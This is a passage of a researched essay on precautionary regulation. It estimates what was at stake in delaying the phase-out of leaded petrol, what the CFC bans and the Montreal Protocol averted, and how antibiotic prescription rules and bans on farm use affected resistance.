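Substitutes for lead would have done some harm too. During the last stage of the phase-out, other additives replaced about a third of the lost knock resistance, and one of them, MTBE, later polluted groundwater. Using benzene as the substitute in the 1920s could have been worse. Cancers and polluted water can't be converted exactly into IQ points, so how much to discount for them is a judgement.

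Finally, lead may affect IQ less than the standard figures imply. Hollingsworth and Rudik mention older estimates roughly half as large, and the Swedish results also give reason to doubt the standard figures.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a ban could save (millions of IQ points) | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| Blood lead from other sources (μg/dL) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Petrol's share of the loss | 33% | 69% | 93% |
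| Compliance | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| Benefit left after harm from substitutes | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Effect on IQ compared with the standard figures | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| IQ points saved (millions) | about 80 | about 350 | about 670 |

The middle estimate is about two IQ points for each person born from 1940 to 1985. The low and high figures are both unlikely, because each requires every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. The assumption about lead from other sources affects the result most. Varying it alone, with everything else at its middle value, gives totals from about 170 million to 470 million IQ points. The assumed strength of lead's effect on IQ matters next most, giving totals from 230 million to 460 million. If the Swedish researchers are right that lead does little below 3 to 5 μg/dL, paint and pipes matter less and the estimate moves towards the high end.

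These totals leave out anyone who died before 2015 and anyone born before 1940. The omission is small for IQ. Americans had about 17 million babies between 1940 and 1945, and 13 million people of that age were living in the country in 2015, but those children had much less lead in their blood than later ones. Counting the missing people would probably add less than 5% to the IQ total. The omission is far more serious for heart disease and other fatal effects, because a count of survivors leaves out the people lead killed. The totals also exclude other countries and the lead still in the soil. Chen and colleagues report that lead from past use of leaded petrol still makes up 30% to 40% of the lead in London's air.

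Delay did more harm as the number of cars grew. Children born in each year of the early 1940s lost about 5 million points in total, before any discounts, compared with about 25 million for each year in the late 1960s. A ban in 1950 would still have avoided about 90% of the loss that a ban in the 1920s could have prevented, and a ban in 1960 about two-thirds. The 1959 decision may therefore have had the most at stake. The Surgeon General's advisers had 33 more years of experience to draw on than Howell's committee, and they accepted a higher dose of lead.

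## CFCs: what the bans averted and what earlier action would have added

Of the four cases, the 1978 American ban on CFC spray cans comes closest to a successful early rule, because it was based on a four-year-old theory rather than measured damage. Nobody had suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer before that theory appeared, so the ban could have come only a few years earlier.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

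Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs damage this layer in four steps:

1. CFCs don't burn, wash out in rain or react with other gases in the lower air, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere.
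2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes free again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can repeat the last two steps, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

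The loss is much faster over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of winter winds traps very cold air in which clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn chlorine into more destructive forms. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine removes most of the ozone at some heights within weeks, creating the ozone hole.

CFCs also stay in the air for a long time. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) gives average lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the two most common types. About 61% of the CFC-12 released in any year is still in the air 50 years later.

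Because of these lifetimes, delay added to later harm. From 1960 to 1974, production grew by about 17% a year for CFC-11 and 12% for CFC-12 (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007, *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*). At that growth rate, the atmosphere broke down only about a tenth as much CFC each year as people were adding, so emissions would have had to fall by roughly 90% just to stop the concentration from rising. Refrigerators and insulating foam also keep leaking CFCs for decades after production ends.

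### From a theory to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory in June 1974. It attracted little attention until later that year, when they used a chemists' meeting to call for a ban on CFCs in products such as hair spray and deodorant. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays. Russell Peterson, who chaired President Ford's environmental council, had worked as a chemist at DuPont, the largest CFC maker. In September 1976 he called for immediate regulation, saying that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty" (quoted in Willi and colleagues).

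The American ban on CFCs in sprays followed in 1978, and Canada and a few Nordic countries also acted. Sprays accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and they were easy to replace because manufacturers could switch to propane and butane, or to pumps and roll-ons. Medical inhalers and a few other essential uses were exempt.

In the next few years the scientific case for further rules seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984. The models behind these figures left out the reactions on polar clouds. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. Anyone who waited for better evidence did eventually get it, but for about five years the new estimates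 would have made them less worried while the hole was forming.

In March 1985, governments had agreed the Vienna Convention, which mainly committed them to research and cooperation. In September 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The signatories knew about the ozone hole, but an international panel did not confirm that CFCs were causing it until 1988, so the treaty was also partly an early rule. Later agreements covered more chemicals and set earlier deadlines. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs for most purposes by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty has now ended almost 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances.

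### Simulations of a world without controls

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody ever controlled CFCs and similar gases, and production grew by 3% a year. It used a NASA model in which the chemistry and the winds affect each other. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

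In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) modelled what would have happened to ozone by 2013 without the treaty. The model combined the actual weather of those years with the extra chlorine that would have built up. In the cold Arctic winter of 2011, ozone would have fallen below 120 Dobson units (the standard unit for the amount of ozone overhead). Scientists usually count anything under 220 as a hole. By 2013 the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger, and the loss over northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled to about 15%.

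Extra ultraviolet light harms plants. A third study, *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021), estimates that without the treaty, plants and soils would have stored so much less carbon that the air would contain another 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide by the end of this century. That would add 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C.

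All three simulations assume that emissions would have grown by about 3% a year without the treaty. This assumption matters more the further ahead a simulation runs. The table shows yearly emissions as a multiple of their 1987 level, at three growth rates, for years near the end of each simulation.

| Yearly growth | 2013 (Chipperfield and colleagues) | 2065 (Newman and colleagues) | 2090 (Young and colleagues) |
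|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| 3% | 2.2 | 10 | 21 |

If growth had been 2% a year instead of 3%, emissions would not have reached the 2065 level in the NASA simulation until about 2103. A 3% rate is reasonable for the first few decades. Velders and colleagues point out that CFC use grew about that fast after the spray-can bans, and that markets for products such as refrigerators tend to grow about as fast as the economy.

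It is much less plausible that governments would have done nothing for 80 or 100 years. The Antarctic ozone hole was already visible, and people would have noticed a large rise in sunburn. Velders and colleagues think that, without the Montreal Protocol, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change would almost certainly have covered most of these gases. The long simulations therefore estimate the harm of never acting, which is greater than the benefit of acting in 1987. The results for 2013 are better evidence of what the Montreal Protocol achieved, because they depend on only 26 years of assumed growth.

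The most quoted health figures are also the most speculative. Willi and colleagues cite modelling by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which the treaty prevents more than 280 million skin cancers, about 1.6 million deaths from skin cancer and more than 45 million cataracts in the United States. The agency valued the health benefits from 1990 to 2165 at about $4.2 trillion. Spread evenly over those 175 years, the deaths prevented average about 9,000 a year. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much CFC people would have used without the treaty, how much time they will spend in the sun and how well doctors will treat cancer several generations from now.

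### What the early cuts achieved

The bans and boycotts of the 1970s reduced world production of CFCs from about 910,000 tons in 1974 to about 850,000 in 1979, a fall of only 7%, although sprays had made up more than half of the market. Manufacturers in Europe and Asia kept filling spray cans with CFCs, and in 1980 the European Community settled for a 30% cut in this use. The world was also using more CFCs in refrigerators, foam and solvents for cleaning electronics. By 1987 production had reached about 1,170,000 tons, well above its level before the bans.

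This growth hid the benefit of the bans but did not cancel it, because those other uses would probably have grown anyway. To estimate the benefit, Velders and colleagues modelled a world in which Molina and Rowland never gave their warning and nobody ever restricted CFCs. In that world, use of the two main CFCs grew by 3% to 7% a year from 1975. They also modelled a world with the early cuts but no treaty, in which use grew by 2% to 3% a year from 1987. They measured the effect on the climate, so their results are only a rough guide to damage to the ozone layer.

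| Scenario | Emissions in 1988 (billion tons of CO₂ equivalent) | Emissions in 2010 (same unit) | Warming effect in 2010 (watts per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, with projections to 2010 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| Early cuts but no treaty | 9.6 | 15–18 | 0.60–0.65 |
| No warning and no controls | 12–18 | 24–76 | 0.8–1.6 |

By 1988, the warning and the early cuts had lowered emissions by 22% to 48%. The 2010 figures for the two hypothetical scenarios are harder to compare because they assume different growth rates. If growth is 3% a year in both, emissions are 18 billion tons with the early cuts and 24 billion without them, so the cuts lower emissions by a quarter. If growth without the warning had been 7% a year, the reduction would be about three-quarters. The higher rate is conceivable, since use was growing faster than that before 1974, but few products grow that fast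 for 35 years.

### What the world could have done in 1975

Willi and colleagues modelled a stronger early response, in which the whole world stops using nearly all CFCs in sprays in 1975. It also halves their use in insulating foam, services refrigerators more carefully and, in 1980, begins to switch some of them to a less harmful gas. The peak level of ozone-destroying chlorine would have been about 20% lower over middle latitudes and about 30% lower over the poles. It would have returned to its 1980 level about 20 years sooner over middle latitudes, and the Antarctic ozone hole would have closed about 25 years sooner. Acting 12 years before the treaty would therefore have avoided 20 to 25 years of thinner ozone, or about two years for each year of delay.

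Even this response would not have prevented the Antarctic ozone hole, because by the time anyone had a reason to act, people had already released too much CFC and had much more stored in equipment. In the model, chlorine over Antarctica peaks at about the level it actually reached in 1985, when Farman and colleagues reported the hole.

Some of the scenario's assumptions are generous about what was possible in the mid-1970s. Willi and colleagues describe the methods as available then, but several of their examples came later. AT&T announced a replacement for one cleaning solvent in 1988, and carmakers announced equipment for recycling the gas in car air conditioners in 1989. Other assumptions are cautious. For example, the scenario leaves out HFC-134a, a substitute that chemists had tested in the 1970s, and leaves the history of halons and other ozone-destroying gases unchanged.

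The larger obstacle was political. Britain and France wanted to protect their CFC industries, and no country could show them any sign of damage. Even in the 1980s, Richard Stolarski, a co-author of the NASA simulation, did not expect the treaty to work so well. He later told NASA Earth Observatory, "I was pretty naive about the politics."

For a worldwide ban on CFC sprays in 1978, rough estimates of the chance that each of the five links would have held are 85% for knowledge, 95% for obedience, 98% for substitutes, 95% for a net benefit and 20% for politics. If the links were independent, the chance of all five holding would have been about 15%, or about 75% without the political obstacle. A ban in a single country had far better odds, as the American ban showed, but it could prevent only a fraction of the ozone loss.

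### A ban before 1974

Nobody had a reason to ban CFCs before 1974. CFCs had replaced ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people or catch fire when a refrigerator leaked. James Lovelock, the British scientist who first measured CFC-11 over the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that it posed no conceivable hazard. Scientists did not work out until 1973 and 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone in a repeating cycle.

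A more realistic early rule would have required manufacturers to find out where their long-lived gases ended up. Such a rule might have led somebody to ask Rowland's question several years sooner. Rowland took up the subject after hearing about Lovelock's measurements, which relied on a detector Lovelock had invented in the late 1950s.

A few years would have mattered a great deal because, at the growth rates of the 1960s, factories made about half of all the CFCs produced up to 1974 in the last five of those years. Still, it is only possible that a tracing rule would have led to the discovery. Someone can know that a gas stays in the air without knowing what it does there, as Lovelock's own conclusion shows.

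### Whether the treaty caused the cuts

The simulations compare a world with controls to one without, but they assume that the treaty was responsible for the controls. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler disputed this in 1997. Many countries cut their CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989 by more than the treaty then required, and richer countries generally cut them more. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the treaty largely recorded what governments were already willing to do.

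Whether an earlier treaty would have worked depends on why countries cut CFCs. If they did so because substitutes had become cheap, a treaty in 1977 would probably have failed. If the treaty itself led companies to develop the substitutes, an earlier one might have led them to do so sooner.

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) provides evidence for the second view. Dugoua used a difference-in-differences design to compare molecules that could replace CFCs with others that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. After countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, patents and scientific articles mentioning the substitutes rose much more than those mentioning the other molecules. Dugoua finds that almost all research on substitutes came after the signing, contrary to the common story that companies already had them ready.

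Chemists had known some of the substitute molecules for years, but companies had little reason to find out how to make them cheaply or test them for safety. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely. This makes the 1975 scenario somewhat more plausible, because a firm deadline might have led companies to develop sooner the methods they announced in 1988 and 1989.

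Dugoua's comparison controls for general trends in chemical research, but it can't fully separate the effect of the treaty from that of the discovery of the ozone hole two years earlier, which also gave companies a reason to work on substitutes. It also covers only part of the change because, according to Velders and colleagues, users avoided about 80% of the CFCs they would otherwise have used by switching to other kinds of product, such as water-based cleaners, or by using less.

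Murdoch and Sandler's evidence is also ambiguous, because companies and governments knew from 1987 that limits were coming and may have cut CFCs early in response. The study's data end in 1989, before the full phase-out, which was much harder than the first cuts. The treaty probably made little difference to the easiest reductions but a large difference to the later ones.

### The harm done by the substitutes

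Refrigerator makers first turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. HCFC-22, the most common, lasts about 12 years in the air and does about 3% as much damage to ozone as the same weight of CFC-11. Because HCFCs still do some damage, the treaty began to phase them out as well. Many manufacturers moved on to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, but are strong greenhouse gases.

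The new harm was much smaller than the one it replaced, at least at first. Velders and colleagues expected HFC emissions in 2010 to equal about 0.9 billion tons of carbon dioxide, while the treaty was preventing emissions equal to 13 to 17 billion tons. But demand for air conditioning was growing, and HFC emissions would have grown with it.

The Kigali Amendment, which governments added to the treaty in 2016, requires countries to reduce HFCs in stages. A bulletin from the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, reports that 164 parties have ratified it. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

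The Montreal Protocol is one of the best examples of an adjustable rule. Its members receive a scientific assessment at least every four years, and can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list without asking every country to ratify the change. This let them accept imperfect substitutes in 1987 and restrict those substitutes later. Most users of CFCs could switch to something else, so the irreversibility parameter in Acemoglu and Lensman's model was low for them, but switching did not remove the CFCs already in the air.

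### The ozone layer in 2026

The Antarctic ozone hole was small and short-lived in 2025 but unusually large in 2026. NOAA ranks the 2026 hole, which averaged 25 million square kilometres during the peak weeks, as the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) reports that it was not as deep as other large holes.

Neither year is strong evidence about recovery, because the weather largely determines the size of the hole in any one season. In 2026 the ring of winds around Antarctica was unusually large and strong. Paul Newman, who led the NASA simulation, estimates that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

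The amount of chlorine over Antarctica is better evidence. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying substances there have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the hole appeared. If present policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level in about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Willi and colleagues estimate that action in 1975 would have brought the Antarctic date forward to about 2041.

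These dates come from a 2022 international assessment and may be optimistic. The treaty does not limit CFCs and similar gases when factories use them as ingredients for other chemicals, and more of these gases are escaping than scientists expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that these leaks, together with spacecraft debris, could delay the recovery by up to ten years.

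## Antibiotics: whether rules on use have slowed resistance

Refiners and CFC makers were few enough for a government to monitor each one, but millions of doctors, patients, pharmacists and farmers decide when to use antibiotics. A rule that keeps an antibiotic from a patient who needs it can also cause that patient's death. Before penicillin, as many as 82% of people with *Staphylococcus aureus* in their blood died, according to *Reliability of disc diffusion testing and molecular epidemiology of penicillin-susceptible Staphylococcus aureus*. About 20% now die within 30 days. But by the 1970s, 80% to 95% of the strains causing these infections were resistant to penicillin, and doctors had to rely on newer drugs.

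### Fleming's warning and the first prescription laws

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, warned about resistance in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945). He imagined a Mr X who buys the drug in a shop for a sore throat and takes too little of it. The surviving streptococci become resistant, Mr X infects his wife, and she dies because penicillin no longer works on her pneumonia. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough." He worried that untrained people would take too little, not that doctors would prescribe too much, so the obvious remedy was to require a prescription.

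British chemists could sell penicillin to the public from 1 June 1946, but only on a doctor's prescription. The newspaper report *Increased Output* had announced this the month before, and Parliament put the restriction into a statute in 1947. American pharmacies could sell penicillin over the counter from 15 March 1945, according to the University of Oxford's *75 years of penicillin in people* (2016). Congress did not settle which drugs needed a prescription until 1951.

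This is a poor natural experiment because the difference lasted only about five years and there are no comparable national surveys of resistance from that time. The available evidence gives no sign that the British law held resistance back. In 1947 the bacteriologist Mary Barber reported penicillin-resistant staphylococci in 30% of a series of 100 patients at Hammersmith Hospital in London, according to King's College London, and by 1948 more than half of the hospital's staphylococci were resistant. Doctors, rather than shops, were supplying the penicillin, and they gave it to many people in the same wards, where resistant strains could easily pass from one patient to the next. Researchers had seen resistance as early as 1942, according to *Factors Contributing to the Evolution of mecA-Mediated β-lactam Resistance in Staphylococci*, well before anyone could buy the drug freely.

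Fleming's example has not come true in either country. The streptococci that cause most bacterial sore throats are still susceptible to penicillin after 80 years of heavy use. Resistance may depend more on how easily a species can develop it than on who is allowed to buy the drug.

Norway had a stricter rule. From 1941 a company had to show that a new medicine was needed, as well as medically justified, before selling it. *Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019) describes how the health director, Karl Evang, and a council of experts discussed penicillin resistance in 1947, when they knew of no clear proof that it was a problem in patients. They first refused several products, such as penicillin pastilles, because overuse might breed resistant bacteria. They later allowed these products on single-use prescriptions, and made antibiotics in general prescription-only. In the 1970s the authorities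 rejected at least ten new cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that work against many kinds of bacteria, on the grounds that older drugs were good enough.

Hobæk and Lie credit this system with cautious prescribing habits that outlasted it. Norway gave up the need clause in the early 1990s to join the European single market, and still has little resistance by international standards. But Sweden and Denmark also have little resistance and never had such a clause, so Norway's low resistance is weak evidence that the clause worked. The Norwegian case is more useful as evidence about enforcement, because officials who decide which products may enter a country don't have to police every prescription.

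### How resistance spreads and why it may persist

An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, leaving their food and space to any that were already resistant because of a chance mutation or a gene copied from another bacterium. The more people use the drug, the faster resistant strains spread. But resistance is often a disadvantage where there is no drug, because resistant bacteria may grow more slowly there.

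A simple model sets the two forces against each other. Let p be the share of bacteria that are resistant, and u the amount of the drug in use, with 1 as the original level. Let b be the yearly advantage that resistance brings at that level, and s its yearly cost to the bacterium. Then:

dp/dt = (bu − s)·p(1 − p)

If people stop using the drug, u is zero and the equation becomes dp/dt = −s·p(1 − p). The odds of resistance, p/(1 − p), then shrink exponentially at rate s. When p falls from 50% to 10%, the odds fall from 1 to 1/9, which takes (ln 9)/s, or about 2.2/s, years. That is about 4 years if s is 0.5 and 22 years if s is 0.1. If s is zero, resistance does not fall.

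The model also supports acting early. Suppose b is 0.7 and s is 0.1. Resistance then grows from 1% to 50% in about 8 years. With a rule that cuts use by 40% from the start, this takes about 14 years. If the same rule is introduced when resistance is already at 50%, resistance keeps rising, because only a cut of more than 86% would make it fall. So an early rule can delay resistance even when a late rule of the same strength can't reverse it.

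Bacteria can also reduce the growth disadvantage that resistance causes. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* describes an experiment in which the biologists Schrag and Perrot grew streptomycin-resistant *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, without streptomycin. They expected resistance to disappear, but the bacteria stayed resistant and acquired further mutations that offset this disadvantage. These compensating mutations are common but not universal. *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion* reports laboratory experiments in which bacteria resistant to several drugs quickly lost much of their resistance, because the mutations that restored their growth also made them more susceptible.

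Another obstacle is co-selection. Bacteria often carry several resistance genes on one plasmid, a loop of DNA that they can copy to each other. Using a drug that any one of these genes protects against then favours bacteria with the whole set. A country can therefore stop using one antibiotic completely and still promote resistance to it by using another.

### What happened when doctors prescribed less

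The best-known success was in Finland. In the early 1990s, erythromycin resistance was spreading among the streptococci that infect throats and skin, and health experts asked doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides, the antibiotic family that includes erythromycin. *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics* (Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues, 1997) reports that use fell from 2.40 daily doses per 1,000 people in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992. Across nearly 40,000 samples, the resistant share then fell from 16.5% in 1992 to 8.6% in 1996. In the model, this is a net decline of about 0.19 a year, which would bring resistance from 50% to 10% in about 12 years.

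Finland had no comparison group, however, and resistance in streptococci also rises and falls as different strains come and go. In one Italian district, resistance fell from 50% to 34% within 18 months as macrolide use dropped, according to *Streptococcus pyogenes erythromycin resistance in Italy*. But *Decline in macrolide resistance rates among Streptococcus pyogenes causing pharyngitis in children* describes a later Italian decline while national use was stable, and mentions a rise in Slovenia despite falling use. The Finnish cut in use probably contributed to the decline there, though it may not explain all of it.

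In Britain, by contrast, resistance to sulphonamides, an older family of antibacterial drugs, showed no fall after their use was restricted. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (Enne, 2001) compared *E. coli* from patients at the Royal London Hospital before and after the national restriction. Prescriptions fell by 98%, from 320,000 in 1991 to 7,000 in 1999, while resistance rose from 39.7% to 46.0%. The rise could have been chance, but the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 0.9 percentage points over the eight years.

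Enne mainly blames co-selection, because one of the two main resistance genes was on large plasmids, some of which also carried resistance to other drugs. Farmers' continued use of sulphonamides is another possible cause. *Resistance among Escherichia coli to sulphonamides and other antimicrobials* (Bean, Livermore and colleagues, 2005) reports that 45.5% of *E. coli* from the same hospital were still resistant to sulphonamides in 2004. Their resistance to chloramphenicol and kanamycin, two other drugs that British doctors by then seldom used, had declined.

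Trimethoprim, a common treatment for urinary infections, is closer to the British case. *Regional Dissemination of a Trimethoprim-Resistance Gene Cassette via a Successful Transposable Element* reports that resistance in Finland rose from about 10% to 40% between 1978 and 1984, and kept rising after the drug was withdrawn, because the resistance gene could move between plasmids and chromosomes. From October 2004 to September 2006, doctors in Kronoberg County, Sweden, cut their use of drugs containing trimethoprim by 85% to test whether this would reduce resistance. *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* reports no significant change in the trend of resistance. But the trial was short. With s at 0.1, resistance of 20% would have fallen only to about 17% in two years, even if doctors had stopped using the drug altogether.

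Results for quinolones, a family of synthetic antibiotics, are more encouraging. According to *Drug resistance reversal*, quinolone prescriptions fell in 16 European countries, and resistance in *E. coli* fell in 15 of them. *Impact of a Primary Care Antimicrobial Stewardship Program on Bacterial Resistance Control* reports that resistance dropped within the first month after Israel restricted quinolones nationwide. This was probably because fewer patients had recently taken the drug, so fewer still carried the resistant bacteria it leaves behind. Competition between strains would take longer to lower resistance across a whole country.

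### Prescription laws and the people who get round them

Many countries that require a prescription for antibiotics have never enforced the rule. Mexico and Brazil began enforcing it in 2010, when they made pharmacies keep records of antibiotic prescriptions. Sales fell in each country by a little over one daily dose per 1,000 people, perhaps 10% to 20% of the total. In the example above, a 15% cut at the start would delay the rise to 50% by about a year and a half.

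Mexican pharmacies adapted by opening doctors' offices next door, where patients could get a prescription after a cheap consultation. Some of those patients probably got better advice than a shop assistant would have given. But the doctors depended on the pharmacies for patients, so they had little reason to refuse to prescribe antibiotics. Neither country tracked resistance well enough to tell whether the law had slowed it.

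The economist Sam Peltzman doubted the value of prescription laws as early as 1987. He compared American death rates before and after federal rules created a class of prescription-only drugs in 1938, and compared countries that enforced such laws with countries that did not. Neither comparison showed that enforcement improved health, and deaths from poisoning were, if anything, more common in countries that enforced the laws. One explanation is that patients under a doctor's care take stronger drugs.

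The usual objections to Peltzman's study are that national death rates are a crude measure and that countries enforcing these laws differ in many other ways. New drugs were also transforming medicine around 1938, which makes a before-and-after comparison difficult. Peltzman also did not measure antibiotic resistance, which harms people other than the buyer, often years later. The study is a fair challenge to the claim that prescription laws protect patients from their own mistakes, but it provides little evidence on whether the laws slow resistance.

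### Farm use and a forty-year delay

Around 1950, farmers found that small doses of antibiotics in feed made animals grow faster. According to *Antimicrobial Resistance and Food Animals*, a British committee led by the biologist Michael Swann linked growth promoters that mattered in human medicine to a rise in bacteria resistant to several drugs, so in 1969 it recommended banning them. Britain adopted much of this advice in 1971, but vets could still prescribe the same drugs, and farm use soon recovered.

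The British approach also depended on knowing which drugs would become important in medicine. From the 1970s European farmers used avoparcin as a growth promoter because doctors did not use it. Avoparcin is a close chemical relative of vancomycin, then a little-used hospital drug, which later became a last resort against resistant staphylococci. Swann's committee had correctly identified the danger, but a rule based on a list of important drugs did not protect vancomycin.

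In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed ending most use of penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed. It had good evidence that resistance could reach people. Stuart Levy, a microbiologist at Tufts University, had recently fed tetracycline to chickens on a farm near Boston, and within a week nearly all their gut bacteria were resistant. After six months, resistant bacteria dominated about 31% of samples from people living on the farm, compared with 7% from their neighbours. But nobody could show how many patients had died because of antibiotics in feed. Congress told the FDA to wait for more research, and a National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 1980 that the existing data neither proved nor disproved a danger to human health.

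The FDA formally dropped the proposal in 2011. Two years later it asked drug companies to stop selling medically important antibiotics for speeding up livestock growth, and by January 2017 they had all complied. A new rule required a vet's order for the remaining uses in feed. Sales of these drugs for livestock fell by about a third in 2017 alone. The changes did not seriously disrupt American farming, although antibiotics probably added less to growth by then than in the 1950s, because farms were cleaner.

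It is much harder to estimate the harm from the forty-year delay. Resistance genes have not measurably declined in animals or people since the American change, though the follow-up has been short. After California restricted farm antibiotics more tightly in 2018, resistance to one group of cephalosporins fell by about 7% in people, while resistance to three other groups of drugs did not change. Farm use may have contributed little to human disease, or it may have been too late by 2017 to undo its effects.

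### What bans on farm use achieved

Denmark's ban on avoparcin in 1995 had a clearer effect. In Danish chickens, the share of *Enterococcus faecium*, another gut bacterium, that was resistant to avoparcin and vancomycin fell from about 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs, the share hardly changed until farmers also used less tylosin, a macrolide, because the bacteria carried the genes for resistance to both drugs together. The EU banned avoparcin in 1997, four more growth promoters in 1999 and the remaining ones in 2006.

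Healthy Europeans carried fewer vancomycin-resistant bacteria after the avoparcin ban. Yet the worst hospital outbreaks were in the United States, where farmers had never been allowed to use avoparcin. American hospitals used far more vancomycin than European ones, and a farm ban can't prevent resistance caused by hospitals' own use of the drug.

*Restricting the use of antibiotics in food-producing animals* (Tang, Caffrey and colleagues, 2017) is the most thorough summary, covering 181 studies of farms or countries that restricted antibiotics. Resistance in animals was usually 10 to 15 percentage points lower with restrictions than without. In people, it was 24 points lower across 13 studies, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 42 points. The difference was 29 points for farm workers but only 9 for people who had no contact with livestock.

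The smaller figure is more relevant to public health, and even that may be too high. Nearly half of the animal studies compared organic farms with ordinary ones, which differ in much more than their use of antibiotics. The few studies that adjusted properly for such differences found a gap of 10 points in animals, compared with 16 in the others. Evaluations of government rules have the same weakness. Of 40 completed by 2025, 37 only compared conditions before and after the rules, with no control group.

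Some of the strongest evidence that farm rules can help people comes from China, which in 2017 stopped farmers from adding colistin, another last-resort drug, to feed. *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply* reports that colistin resistance in *E. coli* from people then fell from 19% to 5%. The fall was quick and large, and Chinese doctors had hardly used colistin, so there are few other plausible explanations.

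Farm bans have also done less harm than farmers feared. *Examination of unintended consequences of antibiotic use restrictions in food-producing animals* describes the main worry, that more animals would fall ill and need treatment. Danish vets did prescribe more for young pigs after the bans, but total farm use in 2001 was still about half its 1994 peak. The Netherlands banned preventive use in 2013, and dairy farmers cut one routine treatment by 63% without affecting udder health. Farmers can also keep treating sick animals. Tang, Caffrey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of different approaches to antibiotic restriction in food-producing animals*, found that rules allowing this reduced resistance about as much as complete bans.

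### Refusing a drug from the start

Australia never approved fluoroquinolone antibiotics for food animals, whereas the United States allowed them in poultry in 1995. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between an early rule and a late one. *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, often comes from chicken. By the early 2000s, only about 2% of *Campylobacter* infections caught in Australia were resistant to fluoroquinolones, compared with about 19% in the United States in 2001.

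The FDA banned fluoroquinolones in poultry in 2005, after a five-year legal fight with a manufacturer. Resistance in the United States did not fall, and ten years later about a quarter of Campylobacter samples were resistant. In experiments with chickens, some resistant strains outcompeted susceptible ones even without the drug, so resistance can spread even when farmers don't use it.

Australia's advantage has shrunk for the same reason. A survey published in 2020 found resistance in about 15% of *Campylobacter jejuni*, the main species, from Australian chickens. The resistant bacteria belonged to a few strains, which had probably arrived with people or wild birds. Refusing the drug seems to have delayed resistance by well over a decade but did not prevent it permanently. The two countries also differ in their farms and their trade in live birds, so the rule may not explain the whole gap.

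### Deaths from resistance and deaths from lack of antibiotics

The GRAM project, an international research group, published the most detailed global estimates in 2024. It estimated that resistant infections directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021. In total, an estimated 4.71 million people died with a resistant infection that year, including those who would have died even if the drugs had worked. The group expects direct deaths to reach 1.91 million a year by 2050 and to total 39 million between 2025 and 2050. An older forecast, which Tang and colleagues repeat, is 10 million deaths a year by 2050, about five times GRAM's forecast of direct deaths for that year.

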